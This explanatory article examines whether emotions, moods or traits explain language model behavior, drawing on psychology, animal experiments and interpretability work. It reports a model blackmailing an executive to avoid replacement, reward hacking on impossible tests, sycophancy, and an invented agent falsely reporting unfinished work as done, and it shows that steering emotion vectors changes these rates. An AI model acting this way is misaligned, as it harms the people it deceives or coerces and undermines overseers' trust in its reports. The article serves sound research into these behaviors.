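# Passing emotional states and stable character traits as explanations of language model behavior

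## States, moods and traits, and where a language model could carry them

Large language models are programs that generate text and power AI assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. These assistants sometimes write as if they were frustrated, desperate or calm. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives several examples. Claude models express distress when users keep asking for harmful content, and joy when they finish a hard debugging job. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning and decisions seemed to get worse when it did. Researchers disagree about whether the psychological concepts of emotion, mood and character trait help to explain such behavior, and if so, which of them do.

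Suppose a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software over many steps without supervision, spends an hour on a bug and fails the same tests five times. The user then gives it the unrelated task of converting a folder of spreadsheets to another format. The agent converts the first ten files, skips the rest, and reports that the job is done.

The agent may have cut the corner because the failures put it into an emotional state, a temporary condition that events set off and that changes how a system responds, and that state lasted into the second task. Or it may have a trait, a tendency to cut corners that it acquired in training, and would have done the same without the failures. A third explanation needs neither a state nor a trait. The log of failed tests was still part of the agent's input, and sloppy work may simply be a more likely continuation of a long record of failure.

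Part of this invented example has a real counterpart. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, tracked an internal signal for "desperate" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model worked on a programming task that it could not honestly complete. The signal rose as the tests failed and dropped after the model wrote a trick solution that passed them. The failures and the trick occurred on the same task, so showing that anything carries over to a different task would take more evidence.

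### Emotion, mood and trait in people

Psychologists distinguish emotions, moods and traits by duration, cause and breadth. An emotion is a short reaction to an identifiable event, and it is about that event. A mood lasts longer, has no single clear cause, and affects how a person responds to many different things. A trait is a lasting tendency to respond in a certain way across many situations.

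*Distinguishing Mood and Emotion* (2026), a review from sport psychology, uses an athlete to illustrate the difference between the two. Anger at an official's decision is an emotion. Irritability that has built up through fatigue is a mood, and it can be just as intense. To extend the example, irritability is a trait in an athlete who snaps at officials, teammates and journalists season after season, rested or not. The review relies on earlier work by Beedie and colleagues, who compared 65 contributions to the academic literature on mood and emotion with written answers from 106 people outside academia. The academics most often distinguished the two by duration, and the non-academics by cause. How the anger feels at the time is not enough to tell whether it is an emotion or a mood, and a single panicky sentence from a language model would not be enough to tell either.

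Emotions can add up to moods. Paul and Mendl (2025), in *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, describe each rewarding or punishing event as causing a short spike in emotion, after which the animal settles slightly above or below its previous level. Enough bad events lower this background level, which is the animal's mood and acts as a disposition. People in a better mood make more optimistic choices when a signal is ambiguous, and researchers also test rats, pigs and dogs with ambiguous signals. This account would cover an agent that has failed five times, if it applies to machines at all.

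The word "anxiety" can refer to either a state or a trait. The State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, a questionnaire from around 1970, measures them separately with two sets of 20 statements. As Spielberger, Gonzalez-Reigosa and colleagues (1971) explain in *Development of the Spanish Edition of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory*, the first set asks people how they feel "at this moment", with items such as "I am tense". The second asks how they generally feel, with items such as "I am a steady person". Spanish grammar marks this difference, and the translators used it where they could, writing *estoy tenso* for the passing condition and *soy una persona estable* for the lasting one. State scores rise before surgery and fall during recovery, while trait scores hardly change under that kind of stress.

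A trait is a tendency to enter a state under particular conditions, not just a state that lasts a long time, so a person can have the trait while calm. People with high trait anxiety show a larger rise in state anxiety than others when something threatens their self-esteem, but Spielberger and colleagues report that they react no differently from others to the threat of an electric shock or an operation. Training might likewise have made the coding agent prone to becoming "desperate", in which case both the state and the trait would belong in the explanation.

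A trait shows only in what people do and feel on particular occasions, so one occasion is poor evidence for it. *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* describes the now common view that a trait is a distribution of states. On this view, an extravert is outgoing more often than an introvert, but not in every situation. *How Similar Are Students' Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions?* (Keller, Yanagida and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which students repeatedly rated their emotions during class. Differences between students accounted for 32% of the variance in anxiety and 23% in frustration, leaving most of the variation unexplained. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* gives a similar share, 18% to 33%, for momentary expressions of the "Big Five", the five broad dimensions psychologists use to describe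 personality.

### How a model produces text

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that generates text in a repeating cycle:

1. Software splits the text so far into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers.
2. The list passes through a stack of layers, often dozens of them, and each layer modifies it. The numbers that the model computes along the way are its activations.
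3. Within each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Every token has a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds the content to pass on. The current token also has a query. The better the query matches an earlier token's key, the more of that token's value the layer mixes in.
4. After the last layer, the model turns the activations at the latest token into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text.

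Then the cycle starts again with the longer text. The matching in step 3 outputs the weighted sum Σ aᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the value of token i. Each weight aᵢ is proportional to exp(q·kᵢ/√d), where q is the current query, kᵢ is the key of token i, and d is the number of entries in a key. The weights add up to one.

Recomputing every key and value at each cycle would waste a lot of work, so the software keeps them in memory, in the key-value cache. The cache adds no information of its own, because anyone with the same model and text could recompute it. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what each layer does, and an ordinary conversation does not change them. These weights are different from the attention weights described above.

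Each new token starts at the bottom layer with a fresh list of numbers and gets information from earlier tokens through attention, so activations do not continue directly from one token to the next as activity in a brain does. Attention in a given layer reaches only what earlier tokens had computed by the time they entered that layer. A result computed in the top layer can therefore influence later tokens only through the token the model outputs.

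### Where the Assistant comes from

Training has two main phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of books, articles, code and forum posts. To predict well, it must represent something about the people in those documents, since a frustrated customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one. In post-training, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", adjusting the weights so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful, accurate and harmless.

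Marks and colleagues distinguish the model from the Assistant, a character whose lines the model generates much as a novelist would. Such a character is called a persona. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, define a persona as the set of characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that stay the same across everything one speaker writes. The same person may write formally at work and casually to friends, but the way their behavior depends on the situation stays constant. Predicting behavior therefore requires knowing both the persona and the situation. By this definition, an agent that works carefully in the morning and carelessly after five failures may have had the same persona all day, so a change in behavior is not, on its own, evidence against an explanation by character.

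Post-training probably builds the Assistant's traits partly from what the model learned in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that internal directions for such traits form early in pretraining and still influence the finished assistant.

### Reading activations and changing them

One of the two main tools researchers use to study a model's internals is the probe, which measures how strongly a concept is represented in the model's activations. To build one for "desperate", a researcher can collect the model's activations on many stories about desperate characters, average them, and subtract the average for stories about other emotions. The difference is an emotion vector, a direction in the space of activations. The probe's reading at a token is higher when the activations there extend further in that direction.

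In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of the same vector v to the activations h at some layer while the model is running, replacing h with h + αv. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α subtracts the concept. If behavior changes, the direction has some causal influence on it. A probe alone cannot establish this, because information can be present in a network without affecting the output.

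Emotion that a probe detects in a model's activations can also be mistaken for the model's own when it is the user's. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025), researchers had two small models reply to emotional messages and trained a probe to identify the user's original emotion from activations at points up to 400 tokens into the reply. The signal faded with distance, quickly for positive emotions, while traces of negative ones lingered. The user's message stayed in the input throughout, so the model could retrieve the user's emotion through attention at every token. The fading therefore need not reflect a mood wearing off in the model, although it resembles one.

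### What can last in a model

There are four places in which something like a state or a trait could sit.

| Place | What it holds | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at one token | The results of each layer for that token | One cycle, apart from the keys and values that go into the cache |
| Context of one conversation | All the text the model can draw on, with its cached keys and values | Until the conversation ends or the software drops older text |
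| Stored memory across conversations | Notes or numbers that a program saves outside the model and supplies again later | Until someone deletes or overwrites them |
| Weights | The tendencies that pretraining and post-training produced | Until further training changes them |

The table rules out some explanations of the coding agent's behavior. If the user had opened a new conversation for the spreadsheets, and no program had saved notes or files from the first, the five failures could not have affected the agent. Its character would have been the same, because character is stored in the weights. Within a single conversation, the failures can affect the agent only through the context.

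Stored memory is a special case because a designer can use it to build a state on purpose. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) describes an agent with an explicit emotional variable, whose value at each turn depended partly on its previous value. Hostile input disturbed the variable, which then recovered. A control version, which worked out the emotion from scratch at every turn, showed neither recovery nor any lingering effect of earlier turns. The experiment tested the variable across the turns of a dialogue, but a program could also save it between conversations. Finding a persistent state in such an agent doesn't require a probe. It is harder to tell whether an ordinary model, with no such variable added, has one.

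### Persistence, carryover and added predictive power

Persistence is the continuation of a state after the event that triggered it has passed. Human emotions persist to a moderate degree, which psychologists call emotional inertia. As *SCoPE* (2026), a paper on recognizing emotions in conversation, summarizes it, past emotional states help to predict the next ones but decay toward a baseline, at a speed that varies with the person and the situation. With a language model, it is less clear when an event has passed. For example, an hour after a test fails, the log of the failure can still be in the context, word for word.

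Carryover is the effect of a state on a task unrelated to what caused it. A state can persist without carrying over. For example, the agent might show signs of desperation whenever the old bug comes up again but handle spreadsheets as it always did. Some researchers who study animals require both persistence and carryover. Paul and Mendl describe a proposal that a state must have four "emotion primitives" to qualify as an emotion: it persists, it generalizes (carries over), it is positive or negative, and it comes in degrees.

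Added predictive power is how much including a state or trait improves a forecast of behavior over a stated simpler forecast. Psychologists use the same test when they compare two measures of one person. Keller and colleagues tested whether the average of students' momentary emotions predicted outcomes such as achievement beyond what the students' own descriptions of their typical emotions predicted. They also tested the reverse.

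Some made-up numbers show why the simpler forecast matters. Suppose the coding agent cuts corners on 10% of its tasks. A forecaster who knows only this will predict 10% every time, with an average squared error of 0.090. Now suppose that one task in five follows a run of failures, and that the agent cuts corners on 30% of those tasks and 5% of the others. A forecaster who keeps track of the failures can reduce the error to 0.080 using only a list of failed tests, without measuring emotion. A measurement of the agent's emotional state would therefore have to bring the error below 0.080 to show added predictive power.

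Someone who could run the model many times on the same text would learn how often it cuts corners there, and would have little use for either states or traits. Psychological descriptions are useful to people with less evidence, such as a developer who has seen the model work on other tasks and wants to predict how it will handle the next one.

None of these definitions depends on whether a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that it does, and Paul and Mendl treat an animal's mood as a disposition that may or may not come with an experience. Two other questions remain. The first is whether describing a model as being in an emotional state improves predictions of its behavior, and whether it does so only if the state persists and carries over to unrelated tasks. The second is whether the character that training gave the model explains its behavior better than an emotional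 state does.

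## The view that an emotion must last and spread to explain anything

On a strict view, calling a model "desperate" helps to predict its behavior only if the desperation outlasts the event that caused it and affects unrelated tasks. Otherwise the word is just another name for the model's reaction to its current input. For example, an agent that writes a trick solution while its tests are failing may only be reacting to the failing tests.

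The best support for this view comes from research on animals. Scientists can't ask flies or hens how they feel, so they have had to find other ways to distinguish an emotion from a reflex.

### Emotions and reflexes

Anderson and Adolphs (2014), in *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, treat an emotion as an internal state of the central nervous system. Particular stimuli trigger this state, which then causes behavior, bodily changes and changes in thinking. The psychologist William James had argued in 1884 for roughly the reverse order, in which people feel afraid because they run from a bear. Anderson and Adolphs treat conscious feeling as another possible effect of the state, so they can look for emotions in a fly without first settling whether it feels anything.

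Theirs is the proposal of four "emotion primitives" mentioned above:

- Scalability means that the state comes in degrees. A change of degree can also bring a change in the kind of behavior, as when a prey animal freezes at a distant predator and flees from a near one.
- Valence means that the state is positive or negative. Its simplest sign is whether the animal approaches something or withdraws from it.
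- Persistence shows in heart rate and stress hormones, for example, which can stay high for many minutes after a threat.
- Generalization includes carryover. Anderson and Adolphs also use the word for two related facts, that many different stimuli can set off the same state and that one state has many different effects.

The first two features, valence and scalability, do little to show that an animal has anything more than reflexes. Pulling a hand away from a hot stove is a reflex that already has a valence, and Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, says that emotions inherited valence from reflexes. Adolphs counts scalability among the features that reflexes lack, since a reflex tends to be all or nothing. But a response can be graded without a lasting inner state, as when a piano key plays louder because someone strikes it harder.

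Persistence and generalization are harder to explain as reflexes, because they appear only after the stimulus has gone or when the animal meets a different one. Anderson and Adolphs describe an insect that reacts to a passing shadow. A reflex is enough to explain the reaction if the insect then behaves exactly like one that saw no shadow, but if it goes on to make different decisions in other situations, something inside it must have changed. They cite a similar case in honeybees. After researchers shook them vigorously, the bees made more pessimistic choices about an ambiguous odor, although the shaking had nothing to do with odors.

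### Worms, hens and mice

In *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response in the nematode*, Tee, Young and colleagues (2023) tested persistence in roundworms, which are among the simplest animals with a nervous system. The researchers placed the worms on a small patch of food and passed an alternating current through the agar beneath them. At 30 volts, the worms sped up from about 0.1 millimeters per second to between 0.2 and 0.3. Five seconds of current kept them moving fast for a minute and a half. The response also came in degrees, since 75 volts for 45 seconds kept them fast for more than two minutes.

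The researchers also checked whether the shock had changed the worms' surroundings. The agar was no warmer after five seconds of current. Worms crawl faster off food, so the shocked worms might have sped up because they had left the food patch, but they sped up just as much on plates completely covered with food. Worms that had just been shocked therefore behaved differently from unshocked worms in nearly identical surroundings. Worms with a mutation that disrupts neuropeptides, which are signaling molecules in the nervous system, stayed fast for much longer, which suggests that the worm's own signaling limits how long the response lasts.

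The evidence for generalization was weaker. Tee and colleagues suggest that the worms' indifference to food might be an example, because the shock changed how they responded to something else. But a worm that crawls past food while fleeing is still giving its first response to the shock and hasn't faced a new problem.

In *Examining affective structure in chickens*, Paul, Edgar and colleagues (2018) tried to measure all four primitives in a single test. They built a box with a red side and a yellow side, each divided into a plain chamber and a striped one. Each of 48 hens was exposed to one of four mildly unpleasant stimuli in one chamber, such as the red striped one, and to no stimulus in the matching chamber on the other side. The hens could then walk freely around the box for ten minutes on each of three days. Avoiding the stimulus chamber on later days counted as persistence, and avoiding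 the neighboring chamber of the same color counted as generalization.

Hens that had felt puffs of air spent about 19 percentage points less of their time in the chamber where it happened on the first day and 18 points less on the second, but the difference was no longer significant on the third. Hens sprayed with water spent about 20 points less time in the chamber where they were sprayed on the first day and still 21 points less on the third. A robotic snake and recorded alarm calls had no significant effect. So two stimuli that were about equally unpleasant at first differed in how long their effects lasted. It was unclear whether the effects generalized. The air-puff hens avoided the neighboring chamber only on the third day, and the water-spray hens never did.

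This is weaker evidence for a lasting emotional state than it looks. The researchers repeated the conditioning before each day's test, so the hens had experienced the puff or the spray again shortly beforehand. The test also measures what a hen has learned about a place. A hen can avoid red stripes because it remembers the cold water there, even if its bad mood did not last.

The mouse experiment in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd, Nair and colleagues, 2024) looked for the state itself by recording neurons in a part of the hypothalamus that helps control aggression. The mice couldn't fight because the microscope required their heads to be held still, so they watched another mouse attack an intruder instead. Some neurons followed a slow pattern of activity that built up and faded gradually, while others followed a fast one.

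After removing the fighting mice, the researchers used light to activate five of the slow neurons directly, in two-second pulses 20 seconds apart. In eight mice, activity across the whole slow population rose with each of the first three pulses, then stopped rising, and it didn't return to its starting level between pulses. When the researchers activated five fast neurons the same way in seven mice, the activity died away after every pulse. The slow neurons behaved roughly like a line attractor, a network that can settle at any of a continuous range of activity levels, except that their activity slowly decayed, with time constants of about 50 to 200 seconds.

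The earlier paper *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (Nair, Karigo and colleagues, 2023) suggested that the attractor could keep a mouse in an aggressive state between attacks, which come at irregular moments during a fight. Vinograd and colleagues showed that activating the right neurons produces lasting activity, but the mice under the microscope did not visibly change their behavior. Their experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that the state persists than that it affects what the animal does next.

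It also connects states with traits. Across the eight mice, how slowly the activity faded correlated closely with the strength of the connections among the slow neurons (r² = 0.87). In earlier work by the same group, mice with more stable attractors were more aggressive. If the two findings are related, aggressive mice may be those whose aggressive states take longer to wear off.

### Why a state that does not last or spread adds nothing

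The worms make the central argument easy to state. Let B be some behavior, X everything that currently acts on the system, and E an earlier event. If B depends only on X, then

P(B | X, E) = P(B | X)

The equation means that someone who already knows the present input learns nothing more about the behavior from the earlier event. Philosophers say that X screens off E from B. The equation is false for the shocked worms. They had the same surroundings as other worms, but their speed depended on whether they had received a shock, so something inside them must have linked the shock to the crawling. When the equation is true, there is no link to explain, so proposing an emotional state as the link adds nothing to the explanation.

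The same argument shows why the state has to both last and spread. Let s stand for the condition the system is in when it meets the new task, for instance "desperate" or "not desperate", and suppose that E can affect B only by changing that condition. Then

P(B | X, E) = Σₛ P(B | X, s) · P(s | X, E)

The second factor is the chance of being in each condition s, given the earlier event E. If the state has worn off, this chance no longer depends on E, and E drops out of the sum. The first factor is the chance of the behavior in each condition. If the state has no effect on this task, that chance is the same for every s, and E drops out again. The earlier event therefore makes a difference only if the state lasts (persistence) and affects the task (carryover).

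The following example uses invented numbers. The coding agent from the earlier example receives the same spreadsheet task many times, sometimes after failing to fix an unrelated bug and sometimes after fixing it. "Cheating" means skipping files and reporting that the job is done.

| Invented case | Chance of being "desperate" when the spreadsheets arrive | Cheating rate if desperate | Cheating rate if not | Overall cheating rate |
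|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state lasts and spreads | 60% after failure, 10% after success | 30% | 5% | 20% after failure, 7.5% after success |
| The state wears off first | 10% after either | 30% | 5% | 7.5% after either |
| The state lasts but does not spread | 60% after failure, 10% after success | 5% | 5% | 5% after either |

The 20% in the first row is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05. Knowing how the debugging went helps a developer forecast the spreadsheet work only in that row. In the third row, the agent is desperate in most of the runs that follow a failure, and a probe might detect the desperation. The developer could still ignore it when forecasting the spreadsheet work, though perhaps not if the agent went back to the bug.

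For a language model, it matters a lot what counts as X. The worms' surroundings kept no detectable trace of the shock, but the log of failed tests usually stays in the agent's context. If X is the whole context, it already includes the failure, so the equation holds almost automatically.

The more useful reading takes X to be only the new task. The equation may then be false, and experiments can test it. But a gap like the one between 20% and 7.5% would show only that the earlier failure matters, not that anything like desperation connected the failure to the cheating. The model could also be continuing a record of poor work, or recomputing its reaction from the log at every token.

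### Zare's conditions for character

Knowing about an emotion is different from being in one. Adolphs illustrates this with S.M., a patient with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain. S.M. could describe fear well, including its causes and how frightened people behave, but handled snakes and spiders without showing any. Adolphs writes that in this respect S.M. had "just what a large language model would also have".

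The comparison is limited because S.M. lacked fear's influence on behavior. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) accepts that emotion representations influence language models' behavior, citing the experiments in which changing them altered how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated, blackmailed or flattered. But Zare claims that this influence does not amount to emotional character, defined as a stable and integrated set of emotional dispositions that someone could judge as good, bad or neutral. The idea comes from Aristotle, who distinguished passing emotions from the settled dispositions that people form by having them repeatedly, as when a person becomes brave by facing fear many times.

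The first of Zare's three conditions for character is regulatory embodiment, which means that some internal variables must matter to the system's own continued operation, and changes in them must reorganize what it does. A robot's battery charge could be such a variable, because it would make the robot's situation good or bad for the robot itself. A language model, by contrast, can represent shutdown as bad for a character in a story while the model itself has nothing at stake.

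An obvious objection is that only a state's causal role should matter, not its medium, so a written description of low charge should work as well as low charge itself. Zare replies that a robot cannot ignore an empty battery the way a model can ignore or contradict a sentence about one. A loop made of text would meet the condition if the system could not ignore or contradict the text.

The second condition is temporal continuity. Past episodes must have a lasting effect on how the agent evaluates new situations and what it expects, and the agent must treat them as its own past. Zare doesn't think a stored log is enough, because it may only add text to the agent's input. For example, an assistant may retrieve a note that a user once helped it and produce grateful sentences, even if the event left it with no lasting sense of obligation.

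The third is an integrated self-model, a representation of the agent's own limits, history and commitments. It coordinates the rest of the system and persists through ordinary changes of context. The agent's values have to be part of this self-model, which excludes values that a developer can change by editing a prompt.

Zare sums up two of the ways to fall short: "Embodiment without continuity yields episodic affect. Continuity without stakes yields a database." In the first sentence, Zare also concedes that simple robots that act to maintain themselves can have real emotional states, even though those states never build up into a history. So for Zare, a state can be emotional without lasting, but it must last and belong to a continuing agent to form a character.

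This demand is far stronger than asking for better predictions. The agent in the first row of the table has no body and perhaps no self-model, yet knowing about its earlier failure improves the forecast. That is enough for a developer deciding whether to check the spreadsheets. Conversely, an agent might meet all three of Zare's conditions even though knowing its emotions would add nothing to what the developer could learn from a list of its recent failures.

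Zare's argument about systems without memory involves both demands. Researchers sometimes describe a model's emotions as attractors, states toward which it tends to return. Zare argues that for a system with neither memory nor regulatory variables, this description refers to the shape of a single probability distribution, not a path that an agent follows over time. This is close to the screening-off argument. Zare acknowledges having argued, but not demonstrated, that the three conditions are necessary, and suggests that others, such as social life or a long development, may matter as much.

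### Problems with the requirement

Anderson and Adolphs say that if robots lack central states, then "by definition they lack 'emotions.'" But knowing about a state could help someone predict behavior whether or not the state meets the definition of an emotion.

Paul and Mendl (2018), in *Animal emotion*, distinguish descriptive definitions, which record how people ordinarily use a word, from prescriptive ones, which specify what a scientist intends to study. Their descriptive definition allows an emotion to be "long lasting or brief", while Anderson and Adolphs's prescriptive definition includes persistence. If someone adopts the second definition and concludes that a fleeting state in a language model is not an emotion, the conclusion follows from the definition rather than from any discovery about the model.

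Which animals have emotions also depends on which prescriptive definition is used, so scientists could agree on everything a worm does and still disagree about whether it has emotions. Flies qualify under Anderson and Adolphs's definition, and perhaps roundworms do too. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls defines emotions as states that rewards and punishments produce, and counts only animals that can learn a new action to gain or avoid something. A third definition, based on work by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, requires the animal to learn which particular reward an action brings and how much that reward is worth to it in its current condition. The key experiments for this have succeeded only in rats.

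Rolls's definition also covers cases in which the emotion need not last. When a food pellet arrives, the rat has an emotion that raises the value it attaches to pressing the lever. The emotion may end in a moment, but the new value remains and affects what the rat does the next day. A defender of the strict view can correctly answer that forecasting the next day's behavior requires knowing the value, not the emotion. But an explanation of how the rat came to value pressing the lever would still include the emotion.

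Brief emotions can also matter while they are happening. Adolphs gives the example of a charging tiger, where anyone who stopped to think would be eaten and fear takes over because it works faster than deliberation. Even if the fear subsided as soon as the tiger had gone and didn't affect any unrelated decisions, it would still explain why the person ran. Adolphs regards emotion's priority over other behavior, together with valence, as more fundamental than its other features. He attributes many of the wider effects on decisions to moods or similar states rather than to emotions proper. The requirement that a state spread to unrelated tasks therefore fits moods much better than emotions.

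Persistence and generalization also don't always occur together. Birds' courtship displays last for some time, but only specific stimuli trigger them and the movements hardly vary. Adolphs places them between reflexes and emotions, and suspects that where to draw the line may be "more a matter of convention than scientific discovery". Paul and Mendl point out that some lasting changes may just be prolonged reflexes, so persistence alone can be weak evidence of emotion.

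"Generalization" covers two things that the strict view tends to treat as one. The first is carryover, as when shaking a bee changes its response to an odor. The second is what Adolphs calls a "fan-in/fan-out" architecture, in which many different threats produce the same fear, and that fear can lead an animal to hide, run or fight. A state can have the second property without the first. For example, an impossible deadline, a failing test and a threat of shutdown might all make a language model "desperate", and its desperation might lead to cheating in one case and blackmail in another. Knowing about the state would then help a developer predict behavior in all these situations, even if the state vanished at the end of each one.

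## The view that an emotion can explain behavior without lasting

Sofroniew and colleagues think that emotions help explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's behavior, although they found no sign that its emotions last. Their definition of a functional emotion sets no minimum duration. It requires only that the model express itself and behave like a person under the influence of an emotion, and that this pattern depend on the model's internal representation of that emotion.

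A person who has just received terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Claude's emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the words the model is about to produce, and a search for a lasting signal of a character's mood found nothing convincing. Yet the model can seem frustrated throughout a long conversation. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that attention may be responsible, roughly as follows:

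1. The model reads a log of failed tests, and its activations at those tokens represent desperation, among other things.
2. Later, the model writes a sentence to which the failures are relevant. Attention brings in information from the log, and "desperate" becomes active again at the current token.
3. The model moves on to a sentence to which the failures are irrelevant, and the signal drops.

The same emotion can return many times in this way, as when someone gets angry each time they reread an old letter but is calm in between. A brain needs continuing activity to maintain a state, whereas a transformer can look up the earlier text when it becomes relevant. Persistence may therefore be the wrong test for a transformer, even if it is a good one for people. Sofroniew and colleagues leave open whether the difference between a lasting emotion and a repeatedly evoked one matters in practice.

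The strict view asks whether an earlier event E still affects the behavior B of a system whose present input X is known. Here the state s only has to make a difference between the input and the behavior:

P(B | X) = Σₛ P(B | X, s) · P(s | X)

If a model cheats more when it is "desperate" than when it is not, given the same input, then the state is part of how the input leads to cheating, even if it lasts for only one sentence. But the text determines the model's activations, so the state can't vary while the full text stays the same unless researchers change it artificially, and they need emotion vectors to do that.

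### How to extract an emotion vector

Sofroniew and colleagues began with a list of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and made a vector for each:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 one-paragraph stories for every combination of an emotion and one of 100 topics, such as a neighbor who wants to install a fence. In each story, a character experiences the emotion but the text does not name it. This produced 205,200 stories.
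2. The researchers ran the model on each story and recorded its activations at every layer. They averaged these over the tokens from the 50th onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. For each emotion, they averaged the results over its 1,200 stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. This removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction.
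4. To clean the vectors, they ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the principal components of its activations, the directions in which they varied most. They took enough components to account for half the variance and removed them from every emotion vector, since variation within neutral text probably has little to do with emotion.

Let āₑ be the average activation for emotion e, ā the average over all emotions, and p₁, p₂ and so on the neutral components, each of length one. Steps 3 and 4 are then

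vₑ = āₑ − ā

v′ₑ = vₑ − Σₖ (vₑ · pₖ) pₖ

where v′ₑ is the cleaned vector. Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great, had just taken 1,000 milligrams of Tylenol, and wanted help getting more. When the researchers changed the dose to 8,000 milligrams, the reading for "terrified" rose in the later layers, although the rest of the cheerful message was the same.

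The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, object that a consistent vector for fear looks more like the meaning of the word "fear" than like an emotion. They point out that in brain-imaging research, instances of the same human emotion produce variable patterns of activity. But the method that produces these vectors averages over 1,200 stories, so it outputs exactly one vector per word. A single "afraid" vector therefore doesn't show that the model represents fear the same way every time.

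### Emotions that the model retrieves before it replies

To separate the user's emotion from the model's, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one they expected in the reply. In one, the user has decided to drive through the night after more than 24 hours without sleep. They took readings at the end of the user's message, at the colon after "Assistant" just before the reply, and over the first 20 tokens of the reply.

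The readings at the colon correlated more strongly with those in the reply (r = 0.87) than the readings at the user's last token did (r = 0.59). The model had therefore prepared much of the reply's emotional tone before it began writing. In all eight cases, the reading for "loving" rose between the user's last token and the colon, whatever the user's mood.

The researchers used the same probes for both measurements, only a few tokens apart, so these correlations show that an emotional tone continues into the start of a reply, but not that the probe reading predicts what the model will do.

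Other tests more directly support the idea that the model retrieves a person's emotion when the text refers back to that person. The researchers wrote 16 short texts that gave two people different emotions and then mentioned each person again. When a word such as "her" referred to the calm person, the "calm" reading was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones.

In another test, a user said their marriage had been going either well or badly, then described an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. Late layers carried some of the difference in the "happy" signal into the description of the party, and the difference was large at the colon before the reply. A model can thus respond differently to the same sentence because of an earlier one, without a strong emotional signal at every token in between.

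The model represents the current speaker's emotion in one set of directions and the other speaker's in another. It does this even when the speakers are "Person 1" and "Person 2", so the vectors are not specific to the Assistant. Zare therefore warns that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a user or a fictional character, and asks for evidence that the representation tracks the system's own history of operation. The "desperate" signal that rose as Claude's own tests failed is partial evidence of this, but the model might produce the same signal while writing about a programmer in a novel. Sofroniew and colleagues accept that the model uses these representations to simulate characters, but reply that the Assistant is one of those characters and that its behavior is what users see.

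### Steering blackmail and cheating

In the blackmail experiment, the model worked as an email assistant called Alex at a fictional company. Alex learned from the company's emails that a new AI system would soon replace it and that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the replacement, was having an affair. The researchers had to use an earlier, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version was too aware of being tested to blackmail anyone in this scenario. The rates therefore show how emotion vectors can affect a model of this kind, but they don't measure how often the released model would blackmail someone.

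A steering strength of +0.05 means adding a vector 5% as long as a typical activation. Without steering, the model blackmailed Kyle in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at +0.05 raised this to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector at the same strength lowered it to 0%.

Reward hacking means passing a test in a way that defeats its purpose. Sofroniew and colleagues measured it on seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. In one, the model had to write a function that summed a list faster than any honest solution could. It could cheat by checking a few numbers, assuming the whole list was evenly spaced, and using a formula for the sum.

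| Behavior and steering strength | Unsteered | "Desperate" added | "Desperate" subtracted | "Calm" added | "Calm" subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in one scenario (0.05) | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Cheating on the list-summing task (0.05) | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Cheating across all seven tasks (0.1) | – | about 70% | about 5% | about 10% | about 65% |

Across the seven tasks, the rate rises from about 5% with "desperate" subtracted to 70% with it added, so the difference overstates how much desperation adds to the model's ordinary behavior.

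Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so an unpleasant emotion was not enough to cause it. Blackmail peaked at a moderate strength of "angry" (+0.025) and then declined, because a very angry Alex told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral doubts. These results are hard to explain if steering merely makes the model more negative. They are easier to explain if some added vectors disrupt its planning, which might also be why both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail.

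Steering also affected sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they should be corrected. Adding "calm", which had prevented blackmail, made the model more sycophantic, as did adding "happy" or "loving". Subtracting these emotions made it harsher.

Emotion did not always show in the text. When the researchers subtracted "calm", the model wrote agitated notes in capital letters before it cheated, but when they added "desperate" on the list-summing task, it cheated in composed, methodical prose that showed no sign of desperation.

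### The persistence that steering adds

Sofroniew and colleagues used steering to keep "desperate" high throughout each blackmail episode, both while the model read company news and while it decided what to do about Kyle. The experiment therefore supplied the persistence that the strict view says an emotion needs. The increase in the blackmail rate from 22% to 72% shows the effect of desperation that lasts for a whole episode. A brief return of desperation at the moment of decision might have a much smaller effect.

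Constant steering may also have changed more than Alex's own emotion. Without steering, the "desperate" signal spiked when the model read Kyle's email begging a colleague to keep the affair secret. Adding the vector at that point could have made Kyle seem more desperate and made blackmail seem more likely to succeed.

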